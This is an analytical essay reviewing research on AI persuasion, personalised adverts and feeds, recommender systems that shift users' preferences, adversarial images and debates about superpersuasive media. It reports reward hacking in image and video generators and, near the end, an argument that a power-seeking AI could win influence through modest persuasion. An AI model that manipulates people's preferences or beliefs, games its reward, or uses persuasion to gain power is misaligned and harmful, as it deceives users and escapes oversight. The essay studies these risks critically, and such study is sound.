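The largest effects in recent research come from text conversations with AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans*, people in the UK discussed a policy with either an AI model or a human, then rated their agreement from 0 to 100. The human persuaders included members of the public, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, some of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000.

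| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The effects are measured against a chat with an AI model about a neutral topic. The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

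The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the checkable factual claims in each conversation from about 37 to 12. The kinds of human and AI persuader that made more claims changed opinions more. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

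A video that relied on the same method might need nearly 1,800 words, the length of six 294-word replies, which would take about 12 minutes to say aloud. A 30-second advert has room for about 75 words. A single picture can convey some things faster than words, such as what a flood looks like, but it could hardly make 37 factual claims. So even if a chatbot is very persuasive, the same company's image generator may not be.

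Conversation may also help by letting the AI tailor its replies to what a person says, including their objections, which a picture cannot do by itself. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people, found conversations 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a fixed written message. Argyle and colleagues found no such advantage, but their conversations were short and used an older model.

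Even these large effects mostly faded. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month. The researchers who tested AI against experts contacted people again after 5 to 10 months. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI had also raised much more money for charity than professional canvassers had, but when people received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation detectably affected how much they gave.

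### From changing minds to winning votes

In the petition experiments described earlier, the AI's effects on attitudes did not predict its effects on signing. Hackenburg and colleagues also asked people how much they had learned from the conversation. Across 15 versions of the AI, the average amount people said they had learned correlated at 0.87 with the change in attitudes, but at −0.15 with the change in signing. Information seems to matter much more for changing people's opinions than for getting them to sign a petition.

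The choice of strategy also mattered less for signing than for opinions. All eight strategies in the second experiment got many more people to sign, but their effects on support for the petition ranged from almost nothing (0.02 standard deviations) to 0.25 standard deviations. An emotional appeal or a request to plan the next step could therefore get signatures without changing many opinions.

Argyle and colleagues found that personalising a message did little to change opinions or stated voting intentions, but it might still affect whether people vote, donate or join a protest. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that comparisons of personalised and generic messages may be misleading if they measure only attitudes. The same caution applies to video, since most of the experiments above measured only what people said they believed, felt or intended.

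The petition results suggest that if supporters mainly need a push, a picture of their own street under water might get them to act, even though it contains no new argument. The opinion studies would not detect this effect. This is only a guess from experiments on text, and the AI-written letters from a parent's own child did not noticeably increase donations. Researchers could test it fairly easily in the United States, where public records show who has voted, though not for whom. They could randomly send people a personalised image, a generic one or nothing, and compare turnout after the election.

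## What happens when a system keeps adapting to the same person?

Most of the political experiments gave each person one message or one conversation. Social media feeds and advertising platforms show the same people new material every day, sometimes for years, and adjust it to their behaviour. So far, this mostly means changing which items a person sees, not the items themselves.

### What platforms do now

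In a call with investors about the last quarter of 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said that the company's apps "feel like algorithms that recommend content". He expected that an AI would soon understand each user and perhaps "even generate great personalized content" for them, according to SVDaily's *Mark Zuckerberg Conference Call Remarks* (2026).

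In July 2026, Meta announced a video generator and an image generator in *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video*. The image generator can draw on Instagram for social context. Later that month, Meta (2026) promised investors that the generators would in future add a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content" to what friends and other creators post.

The improvements that Meta reported as already working were in ranking. An AI model now analyses the topic and tone of every public Instagram post to match posts to people better. PetaPixel's *Meta Says It Has Scanned Every Single Public Instagram Post* (2026) reports that more personalised recommendations raised the number of times people opened Instagram by 0.15 per cent, or 15 more for every 10,000. Facebook has also begun to let people write what they want to see more of, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Launches Prompt-Based Feed,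 Reels Customization* (2026).

Generation is much more common in advertising. More than nine million small businesses use at least one of Meta's AI tools for making adverts, and use of its image generator more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip* reports that Meta is introducing tools to help advertisers base creative decisions on how earlier adverts performed. These tools help advertisers adapt their adverts to past results, but they don't adapt adverts to any one viewer's responses.

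The two kinds of system can still tailor adverts to individuals to some extent when they work together. For example, a shop can use AI to generate five versions of an advert cheaply, and the platform can show Ana the one it predicts she is most likely to click. Unlike NextAds, this arrangement does not create a sixth version based on how she reacted to the other five.

Feeds made up entirely of AI video have worked in a similar way. OpenAI's Sora app, released in September 2025, let people make short clips from written descriptions and share them. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, its developers said they ranked the feed to encourage people to make clips, not just scroll. About 70 per cent of returning users made something. Users still chose what to make, and the app used its ranking system to determine who saw each clip.

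OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close the Sora app, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reports that the company has since been planning to revive it. Meta's rival feed, Vibes, also relies on users to create and share its clips. Meta began testing Vibes as a separate app in Brazil and Mexico, according to Social Media Today's *Meta’s Testing a Standalone AI Video App* (2026).

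AgenticGen, TikTok's advert generator, makes videos for products, not for individual viewers, and it learns slowly. Bu and colleagues collected their training comparisons over a month because each video has to run for some time before its click rate is reliable. A system that waits this long can learn which videos sell a product, but it can't respond to a viewer who has just swiped one away.

### Advert text that learned from clicks

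Meta's largest published trial of a generator trained on viewers' reactions used only text. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial of AdLlama, a language model that suggests new wordings for an advert that a business has already written.

Many advertisers had previously run several wordings with the same picture, title and intended audience. Jiang and colleagues used pairs of these to train a reward model on click rates, as AgenticGen's developers did with pairs of videos. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries outputs and adjusts itself to get higher scores. For an original advert x and a new wording y, the score was roughly

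r(x, y) − β × (drift from the original language model) − α × (length of y).

Here r is the reward model's prediction. The other two terms discourage strange text and the long adverts that the model otherwise tended to write, and β and α set how strongly they do so.

For ten weeks in early 2024, the trial randomly assigned 34,849 advertisers in the United States to use either AdLlama or an ordinary language model that had learned to imitate good adverts. AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7 per cent, from about 3.1 to 3.3 clicks per 100 showings. The uncertainty is large for such a big trial. The 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the reported standard error, runs from under 1 per cent to about 13 per cent.

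Better wording may not explain the whole gain. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5 per cent more versions of their adverts, and Meta's delivery system shows the best-performing versions more often. Having more versions to choose from could therefore have raised the click rate even if the average wording was no better. That would still be a benefit of the tool.

AdLlama learned from thousands of people's reactions to each wording and received no information about who would read the wording it wrote. It also learned only once, from old data. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding the results of its own adverts back into training, which would let it keep adapting to the audience as a whole. Adapting to one person in this way would bring back the problem of having too few clicks to learn from.

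### Persuasion profiles

Researchers have adapted messages to individuals for longer in health programmes, where people agree to take part and their behaviour is easier to record. *Personalizing persuasive technologies* (Kaptein, Markopoulos and colleagues, 2015) describes one method, the persuasion profile, which is a set of estimates of how well different persuasive strategies work on one person. For example, one person might respond to experts and another to hearing what other people do.

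A system can get the estimates from a questionnaire or from behaviour. If Ana acted on three of ten reminders that quote a swimming coach and one of ten that mention other beginners, her profile would show a higher estimate for the coach. A gap this small could easily be luck, so a well-designed system would keep trying both, as the bandit methods for choosing clips do.

*Adaptive Persuasive Systems* (2012), an earlier trial by the same group, used the questionnaire to profile 73 people, then sent them text messages for two weeks encouraging them to snack less. Snacking fell more among people whose messages used the strategies they had seemed most open to than among people who got strategies at random or strategies expected to suit them badly. The random group makes this better evidence than a comparison with mismatched messages alone. But the questionnaire fixed each profile at the start,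 so the trial tested messages tailored to each person, but not a system that keeps adapting to their responses.

### Prompts to walk more

HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages walking, shows how quickly people can stop responding to suggestions. In *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity*, Klasnja, Smith and colleagues (2019) followed 44 adults for six weeks. Up to five times a day, the app decided at random whether to send a suggestion that fitted the person's current situation. With up to 210 of these decisions per person, the researchers could compare what the same people did with and without a suggestion.

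| Extra steps in the next 30 minutes | At the start | Average over six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Any suggestion | 167 | 35 |
| A suggestion to walk | 271 | 59 |

At first, walking suggestions more than doubled the roughly 250 steps people normally took in half an hour. The average increase over the whole trial was less than a quarter as large, so a one-day study would have made the app look several times more effective than it was.

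The suggestions fitted the weather and time of day, but this version of the app did not learn what worked on each person. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) describes a version designed to do so. The new version uses reinforcement learning to decide when to send a prompt. It also keeps a running count of recent prompts, so it can hold one back when sending it would gain a few steps now but make the person less responsive later.

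The best test of whether such learning adds anything is *A personalized exercise assistant using reinforcement learning* (2025), a trial by Lee and colleagues with 13,463 users of Fitbit activity trackers. One group received no prompts, another received random ones, and a third received prompts chosen by fixed rules. A fourth group received prompts chosen by a reinforcement learning program that kept learning from the results.

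After a month, people in the learning group were taking 296 more steps a day than those with no prompts, and 218 more than those with random prompts. The 218 steps are the benefit of adapting, an increase of roughly 4 per cent on the starting average of about 5,600 steps a day. After two months, the lead over people with no prompts had shrunk to 210 steps, so the effect lasted for weeks but was small and seemed to be fading.

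It is also hard to tell whether such a program has learned anything about a particular person, because a program that reacts to random ups and downs will treat people differently even if they are all the same. *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) describes a check for this, using data from a later HeartSteps trial. The researchers rerun the program many times on simulated people who do not differ in the respect being tested, and see how often it appears to personalise anyway.

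These trials mostly used short written prompts from a prepared stock. A generator could add new pictures or videos, which might keep people interested for longer. The learning method would be the same, but everyone in these trials had volunteered to be more active, and a sensor recorded the result within minutes. Persuasion would usually lack both advantages, as it would for someone trying to change Ana's opinion of a candidate.

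### Changing people's feeds at random

Social media feeds adapt to people who haven't asked to be changed. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of removing the usual ranking. They showed some Facebook and Instagram users the newest posts first for three months around the 2020 US election. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform.

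People with the chronological feed spent roughly a fifth less time on Facebook and a tenth less on Instagram than people with the ranked feed. They also saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. But removing the ranking had no detectable effect on their political attitudes, their knowledge or how much they disliked the other party.

However, the comparison may not have been with Facebook's usual ranking. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out in a reply that Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election that reduced the spread of unreliable news. If so, the trial measured the effect of removing an algorithm that was limiting unreliable news more than usual.

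Removing an algorithm may also fail to undo its earlier effects. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned nearly 5,000 X users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one increased engagement and made some political opinions more conservative. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

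The researchers found that this was likely because the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the ranking stopped. This could also explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect, since nearly all their participants had used ranked feeds for years. A trial that only turns ranking off may miss a change that happened long before people enrolled.

The posts a feed ranks highly can also affect political attitudes. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people. After ten days, this changed how warmly people felt towards the opposing party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The extension applied the same rule to everyone in each group, so the effect did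 not depend on learning what would work on a particular person.

In the closest experiment to a video feed, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a site that resembled YouTube and gave nearly 9,000 people balanced or politically slanted recommendations. The recommendations affected what people watched but had little effect on their opinions about policy. Each person's exposure was short, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of months of viewing.

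None of these experiments isolates the effect of adapting to an individual. A chronological feed is personal too, because people choose whom to follow. A ranked feed adapts to the person, but it also favours posts that hold nearly everyone's attention. To separate these two effects, researchers could give some people a feed ranked for them and others a feed ranked for somebody else with similar interests, then compare the groups' viewing time and attitudes after several months.

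### Changing what a person wants

The X users who followed new accounts also changed what their feeds would show them next. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) examine this kind of feedback in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. A system that maximises engagement over a long period may learn to change people's preferences, even if nobody intends it to, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others.

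Suppose the system shows item a₁, then a₂ and so on, up to a_T. Let θ_t stand for the person's preferences at step t, and r for the engagement that results. The system tries to maximise

r(a₁, θ₁) + r(a₂, θ₂) + … + r(a_T, θ_T),

while each item can alter the preferences that follow:

θ_{t+1} = g(θ_t, a_t).

If the system optimises for only one item (T = 1), it gains nothing by changing the person's preferences, because later items don't count. With a larger T, showing an item that does badly now can be worthwhile if it makes the person easier to engage later.

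In an invented example, a viewer watches gardening clips for 60 seconds each and clips of people arguing for 40. Each argument adds two seconds to the time the viewer spends on the next one, up to a maximum of 100 seconds. Ten gardening clips would give 600 seconds of viewing and ten arguments 490, but 100 gardening clips would give 6,000 seconds and 100 arguments 9,070. The totals are equal at 21 clips. A system that plans further ahead than that, with viewing time as its only goal, would show the viewer only arguments, even though it has no information about politics.

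Carroll and colleagues propose that developers predict how a new recommendation system would change people's preferences before anyone uses it. Developers would compare the predicted change with a baseline, such as how preferences would develop without the system's influence, and penalise large departures. In the researchers' tests, this reduced manipulation while keeping much of the engagement. But the tests used simulated users whose preferences followed rules the researchers had written. They show that a system can have an incentive to manipulate users, but they don't measure how strong that incentive is in real feeds.

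Choosing the baseline is also a matter of judgement. People's tastes change whatever they watch, and sometimes people want them to change. Someone who gradually comes to enjoy opera through recommendations may be glad of the change, but a strict penalty would have prevented it.

Real platforms may create this incentive even if their ranking programs only predict the next click, because engineers compare versions of a program and keep the one that brings people back more often. This rewards effects that take weeks to appear. According to PetaPixel, Zuckerberg called longer viewing and more resharing "strong indicators of better content-to-user matching". They could equally indicate that users had changed to match the content, and viewing time alone isn't enough to distinguish the two.

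A generator could strengthen the incentive. A feed that relies on existing videos gains little from giving someone a taste that few videos satisfy. That limit disappears if the system can make any number of clips to suit the taste.

### Fading and fatigue

Repeated contact helps a persuader because it can renew an effect before it fades. About 40 per cent of the effect of political conversations with AI remained after a month, which is equivalent to keeping roughly 80 per cent each week. If every weekly message had the same initial effect, the total would build up to five times the effect of one message.

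But people also tire of messages, as the HeartSteps users did. Suppose each weekly message has 10 per cent less effect than the one before. Counting the first message's effect as 1, the total effect after n messages is

S_n = 0.8 × S_{n−1} + 0.9^{n−1}, with S₀ = 0.

The total now peaks at about 2.7 after six weeks. By week 22, it has fallen below 1, so the person is less persuaded than after the first message. The fatigue rate is invented, but the example shows why a system's success in its first month is a poor guide to its effect over a year.

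People's attitudes towards advertised brands show a similar rise and fall. *Advertising Repetition* (Schmidt and Eisend, 2015) combined many experiments and found that attitudes were most favourable after about ten exposures to a brand's advert. Recall kept improving until at least the eighth exposure. A system that maximises recall could therefore keep showing the advert past the peak in attitudes and make people like the brand less.

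Generating new material should help when people are tired of a particular picture. It helps less if they are tired of the product, or have noticed that every clip is trying to sell them something. Personalisation may make this worse by reducing variety, as it did in the NextAds tests.

Fatigue limits learning too. If Ana has a 5 per cent chance of clicking on the first advert, and the chance falls by a tenth with each advert after that, she will average at most 0.5 clicks, however many adverts she sees. Halving the rate of fatigue would double that limit, a far larger gain than JD.com got from grouping its shoppers. A persuader might therefore do better to show Ana fewer adverts than to study her more closely.

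### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Some versions of such a loop would be illegal in the European Union. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" under certain conditions. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and it must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Under the Act's introductory text, ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation, so a loop that sells Ana swimming lessons with honest videos would be allowed. A loop that learned to send a gambling addict fake videos of friends winning money, and drove the addict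 into debt, would probably be banned. Cases between these are harder to judge. If a system finds a manipulative technique by maximising clicks, without anyone choosing it, lawyers could dispute whether it is "purposefully" manipulative, although the Act covers effects as well as aims. Regulators would also have to show that the technique caused the decision, which is difficult when the person has seen thousands of slightly different items that nobody else has seen.

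## Could a longer search find images far more powerful than any known today?

Most effects measured so far are small, such as a few more clicks or a shift of a few points in opinion that then fades. Some AI researchers think these results are a poor guide to what is possible, because nobody has searched hard enough for more powerful images. Their argument has two main versions.

### Karpathy's argument

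In 2025, after Google had released the video generator Veo 3, the former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy made the case that The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Video Platforms Will Make TikTok Look Tame* quotes at length. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A platform such as TikTok can only rank a finite stock of videos, which people make at some expense while learning what viewers like. This is a weak way to search for videos that hold attention.
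2. A video generator is a neural network, so software can calculate how each of its internal settings affects the video.
3. A platform can measure engagement, pupil dilation or advert clicks, and use any of these as its objective.
4. The platform could therefore optimise videos directly for the response it wants, and the results would be much more powerful than anything in today's feeds.

Karpathy adds that a platform might not even have to change the generator's settings, because repeatedly improving the prompts may be enough.

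The existing search has probably been more thorough than the first premise implies. Millions of creators copy whatever succeeded recently, and platforms have tested the results on billions of people for years. That process produced the staring, open-mouthed faces on YouTube thumbnails, so some of the easy gains may already have been found. However, human creators have never been able to make a video for one viewer and then remake it when that viewer swipes away.

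The Algorithmic Bridge goes further than Karpathy, predicting that young people's viewing could rise from three hours a day to 12 and that videos could become 10 or 100 times more addictive. Its figures imply at most a fourfold rise in viewing time, and a hundredfold rise would be impossible because it would require 300 hours a day.

### Sohl-Dickstein's argument

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who helped to run the experiments with adversarial images, starts from those results instead. The argument of Sohl-Dickstein (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, a short talk, has these steps:

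1. A small change to an image can make a machine vision system report almost anything, for example that a bear is a truck.
2. Some of these changes also bias people's choices, so people share part of the weakness.
3. A system that generated video, sound and text live, and knew one person's online history, could find much stronger effects on that person.
4. Such a system could therefore leave the person addicted or outraged, or choose which soft drink they buy.

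Experiments support the first two steps, but the measured bias was only 2 or 3 percentage points for the smallest changes. In a demonstration during the talk, about 50 per cent more hands went up for the picture altered towards "cat" than for the one altered towards "truck". If everyone voted once, that is a split of 60 to 40, a larger bias than the experiments found on average. But the demonstration used only one pair of pictures, and the audience could see how others were voting.

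The third step has much less support. Sohl-Dickstein's evidence is personal experience of how two hours can disappear on Twitter, whose algorithm only rearranges existing posts. That is a reason to worry about how algorithms affect attention, but it doesn't show that a stronger one could also control what someone believes. Sohl-Dickstein presents adversarial images as "a motivating example" rather than proof.

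Elsayed and colleagues had raised the same possibility in 2018, when they listed stimuli that "hack the brain" among the more speculative risks of their work. They also suggested that altered images might help air traffic controllers and radiologists stay alert.

### Where would the gradient come from?

Karpathy's second premise is true of the generator but not of the viewer. Let θ stand for the generator's settings, V for the video it produces and R for the viewer's response. To improve the response by gradient descent, a system needs

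dR/dθ = (dR/dV) × (dV/dθ).

Software can calculate how the settings affect the video (dV/dθ), but, as with adversarial images, nobody can calculate how each detail of the video affects the viewer (dR/dV).

One solution is to estimate the missing part from real reactions, by showing variants and favouring those that do better. Even a small video generator has more than a billion settings, so testing each one separately would take more than a billion showings. Practical methods change many settings at once, or search far fewer controls, as the fear experiment did. A platform could also combine millions of viewers' reactions, but it would then learn mostly about people in general.

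The other solution is to replace the viewer with a surrogate model that software can differentiate. Chen and colleagues did this with models of individual people's brain responses. The software can then calculate the model's gradient exactly, but that gradient may differ from the person's.

Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, tested whether a very good brain model could stand in for viewers. The model, TRIBE, was trained on over 500 hours of recordings and beat more than 260 other teams' entries in a 2025 competition to predict brain responses to film. Sahu and Pandey used it to predict how strongly 48 YouTube videos would drive the brain during each second of their first minute. They then compared these predictions with YouTube's graphs of the moments that viewers replay most.

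After adjustment for position in the video, since people often replay openings, the average correlation was 0.06 and could easily have been zero. Measuring the video's loudness did about as well, at 0.04. A more elaborate method, trained to turn TRIBE's predictions into replay graphs, reached 0.47, but so did a method that ignored the brain predictions and always guessed the average graph of the other videos.

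Replaying a moment is different from being unable to stop watching, and TRIBE covers only the brain's outer surface, not deep areas involved in reward. A platform would also have little reason to use a brain model when it could train directly on viewing times. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using neuroscience as a shortcut than against Karpathy's proposal. If a search used pupil dilation, as he suggests, it might succeed just by making the video dimmer, because pupils also widen in the dark.

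### When the search pushes too hard

A surrogate model learns from ordinary videos, so its scores can become unreliable when a strong search moves towards extraordinary ones. In *CoRe*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a small video generator to raise the score given by a fixed model of video quality. Without any constraint on the generator, the videos began to blur after about 15 updates, developed grid patterns by the 24th and collapsed by the 100th, although the score had risen rapidly.

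A gentler version of the training also kept the generator close to real footage. Over 1,000 updates, the score rose from 0.64 to 0.74, but a separate automatic measure of movement fell from 68 to 28 out of 100, and one of image quality fell from 68 to 64. The generator had moved to a kind of video that the scoring model had not been trained to judge but happened to rate highly.

Optimising still images fails in similar ways. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator on several widely used scores and got warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Combining two scores helped only partly. They then tested the scoring models on 202 pairs of pictures, each with one flawed and one unflawed picture. A popular model of human preference scored the unflawed picture higher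 in 108 pairs, barely better than chance.

Developers can repair such failures once they notice them. Hong and colleagues used about 200 example pictures to build a detector for visual flaws, and adding it to the training made the results more realistic. Su and colleagues refitted their scoring model several times before each change to the generator, using both real videos and the generator's latest ones. This prevented the collapse and improved most measures of quality.

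But this second repair keeps the search close to what is already known. The main part of the training stops raising a video's score once it matches that of a good real video on the same subject. That suits someone who wants realistic footage, but it can't produce a video far more powerful than any real one. To produce one, a system would need people's reactions to the new videos.

Some advertisers already collect such reactions. *Evolving Creatives with Clicks* (2026) describes a model that suggests edits to advert pictures. Its developers first trained it on about 100,000 examples, then put the edited pictures online and trained it again on the clicks those pictures received. Training on recent data seems to work better. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes chatbot characters repeatedly retrained to be more engaging. Training on requests sent to the latest version raised a measure of engagement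 depth by 10.6 per cent more than training on requests sent to older versions.

The best reply on Karpathy's behalf is that a platform can search in small steps, measuring real viewers' reactions and correcting its model before each new search. Over many rounds, it could arrive at videos very different from today's. But each round has to wait for viewers to react, which is a much greater obstacle with one viewer than with millions.

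### Superstimuli and flashing lights

If people's responses to images follow a bell curve, searching through more candidates brings diminishing returns. A longer search would find far more powerful images only if some images draw much stronger responses than the curve predicts. Animals do respond this way to some objects, called superstimuli. A superstimulus is an artificial stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural things the response evolved or was learned for. The biologist Niko Tinbergen found that hungry gull chicks, which normally peck at a red spot on a parent's bill, pecked more at a thin red stick with white bands than at a realistic model of the parent's head.

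Elsayed and colleagues cite a similar case from nature, the cuckoo chick, whose begging calls and appearance lead birds of other species to feed it in preference to their own young. They suggest that adversarial images are superstimuli for neural networks, and worry that images designed to affect people's emotions or behaviour might transfer from machines to people in the same way.

These examples show that the strongest stimulus need not look like anything in nature, so a search limited to realistic pictures could miss it. But the banded stick only makes a chick do more of something it already does, and no pattern of bands would teach it to avoid its parent. The nearest human equivalents are probably sweets and slot machines, which people can find very hard to resist but which don't change their politics. Superstimuli therefore make it more plausible that images could keep people watching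 compulsively, but not much more plausible that images could control what people believe.

Flashing lights can have an even more dramatic effect. In 1997, an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* in which red and blue flashed about 12 times a second sent hundreds of Japanese viewers to hospital, some of them with seizures. So images on an ordinary television can strongly affect the brain without persuading the viewer of anything. Most viewers were unharmed, so the effect varies greatly between people, and someone who knew which viewers were vulnerable could target them.

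A seizure, however, is a breakdown of normal brain activity, and many different disturbances can break a complicated system. A change of belief has to leave nearly everything else working. To make Ana distrust her swimming coach, for example, a video would have to change her opinion of that one person, and the new opinion would have to fit with her memories of their lessons. Seizures caused by flashes are strong evidence that images can injure people. But flashes contain no information about the coach, so they provide almost no evidence about whether a pattern could plant a chosen idea.

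### Is there a hidden key?

People on internet forums about AI have argued for years over whether some strange pattern could have a powerful effect on a person's mind, as a meaningless speckle can change a neural network's answer. One objection is that adversarial images transfer between systems. If the same image affects several networks and also people, whose brains are built very differently, the cause is probably something that any good visual system would notice, such as a hint of fur or a curved ear. The images that transfer best also tend to look more like the thing they are meant to be mistaken for. The experiments that Sohl-Dickstein cites would then be evidence for the influence of ordinary, meaningful features and against the existence of such a pattern.

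The objection doesn't rule out an image that would be extremely powerful for only one person. Such an image would not transfer, so experiments that rely on transfer could never find it, and their failure to do so isn't evidence that none exists. Finding one would take a detailed model of that person, and today's models of individuals are far too crude.

Ordinary features can also be powerful. Gaziv and colleagues found "wormholes", in which fairly small changes to an image led most people to report the wrong animal. A comment in the forum discussion *ironing out the squiggles* cites them as a sign that human judgement is not fully robust either, and raises the concern that an AI system trained on people's judgements might find cases where those judgements go wrong. But the changes worked by adding visible parts of the other animal, so they relied more on recognisable features than on hidden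 patterns.

### Would the effect survive?

A second objection is that the image's influence would have to last after the person stops looking at it. People sleep, talk to friends, notice contradictions and return to their habits. If the influence depends on putting the brain into one exact state, the next conversation would disturb it. For an influence to last, a person who starts to doubt it has to find reasons to come back to it.

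Conspiracy theories can do this, because a believer can treat each denial as further proof. A group of friends who share a belief can do it too. Both work through ordinary motives such as pride, fear and loyalty, and it is hard to see how a flickering pattern could do the same.

But some persuaders don't need a lasting effect. A fraudster only needs the victim to stay convinced until the payment goes through, and a feed can renew a fading influence every day. A brief effect can also have lasting consequences. For example, X's ranked feed led people to follow accounts that they kept following afterwards. Self-correction is therefore a good reason to doubt that one picture could change a person for life, but a weaker reason to doubt the influence of a feed that the person opens 20 times a day.

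### How much persuasion is enough?

The essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that the debate about hidden keys is beside the point, because an AI system seeking power would need to be only somewhat better at persuasion than talented people. It could support several ambitious politicians at once, drop those who failed and wait for a crisis, much as Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance. It might also need to win over only a few people, such as the heads of AI companies.

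A small effect can matter if a video reaches enough people. If a video changed one vote in 500, showing it to ten million voters would change 20,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. The video would not need to be a superstimulus, or even personalised.

The essay also reports the objection that prompted it, which is that power is competitive and people adapt to new tricks and push back. If both parties can use the same generator, much of each one's advantage will cancel out. Fact-checkers, regulators and viewers will respond as well. The essay replies that dictators have overcome such resistance before, but its examples are people who succeeded, and it admits that most people with such ambitions fail. Competition should also be a weaker check when only one side has the best system, or when nobody else can see what that system shows each viewer.

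People in these debates often disagree because they have different levels of persuasion in mind.

| Level | Example | Who can already do it |
|---|---|---|
| A small choice | Clicking on an advert or trying another brand of coffee | Ordinary advertisers, with some viewers |
| A costly choice | Buying a car or giving to charity | Good salespeople, canvassers and AI chatbots, some of the time |
| A life's commitment | Leaving a career and family to join a movement | A few cult and political leaders, with some followers |
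| An act against someone's firmest wishes | Harming a person they love | Nobody, reliably, through words or pictures alone |

Success at one level is weak evidence about the next, because the methods differ. A cult leader may control whom followers see and how they spend their days, and can offer them friendship and status, but a picture can do none of this.

Commenters on the essay reply that an AI system could also persuade a charismatic person to help, so it would not be limited to pictures. One suggests that images, video and sound give it more "subconscious bandwidth" than words. But film studios and advertisers have used all three for decades, and video's measured advantage over a transcript is modest.

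Another commenter points out that if a system could simulate someone accurately, it could try many messages on the simulation and use whichever worked best. That would turn persuasion into the kind of search that computers do well. Current simulations of viewers barely capture how one person's reactions differ from another's, but accurate simulation is probably the assumption that better AI would change most.

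### Three forecasts

The arguments of Karpathy and Sohl-Dickstein combine three forecasts that deserve very different levels of confidence.

The first possibility is better adverts, which generated images have already produced for audiences as a whole. *Pinterest Canvas* (2026) reports that replacing the plain white backgrounds of product photographs with generated scenes raised click rates by 18 per cent, and extending pictures vertically raised them by 12.5 per cent. Clicks leading to visits of at least 30 seconds rose by only 7.6 and 6.8 per cent respectively, so the new pictures attracted many people who soon left. The pictures were not tailored to individual viewers. Confidence in personalised adverts should rise if people spend more over several months when shown adverts made for them than when shown equally good adverts made for somebody else, and fall if that gap stays close to zero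 as the models of individual viewers improve.

Compulsive viewing is plausible but unproven. People already lose hours to feeds that only rank existing videos, and viewing time is easy to measure and optimise. So far, though, generated images have brought only small gains. In a week-long test, *CharacterFlywheel* found that letting its chatbots make pictures on request raised a measure of engagement breadth by 1.7 per cent. OpenAI's decision to close Sora also suggests that people don't necessarily find a feed of generated clips irresistible, although Sora only ranked what its users made.

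A good test would randomly assign people to either a feed of videos generated and adjusted for them individually or an equally polished feed adjusted for the average viewer. It would be worrying if people with the personal feed watched much more, kept doing so after the novelty wore off, and tried to cut down but failed. If their viewing returned to normal within a few weeks, or the extra time only came from other apps, the forecast would look weaker. Long viewing alone would not be conclusive, because people also spend hours on things they are glad to have watched.

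The idea that images could control belief has the least support. No experiment described so far has found an image that changes a firmly held belief in a chosen direction, except through its ordinary meaning, and the best-known extreme stimuli either amplify an existing response or disrupt the brain. The most alarming discovery would be two portraits that look the same to a viewer, who nevertheless trusts the person in one of them much more, even after hearing evidence against that person. Confidence that images can control belief should also rise if their effect kept growing as a system collected more data about someone, and lasted for months.

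Far more powerful images should seem less likely to exist if researchers built much more accurate models of individual viewers, used them to search thoroughly for such images, tested the results on those viewers and still found only images that work for obvious reasons. This wouldn't rule out a stronger image, because there are too many possible images to search them all. But it would be much better evidence than today's lack of examples, because nobody has yet run such a search.
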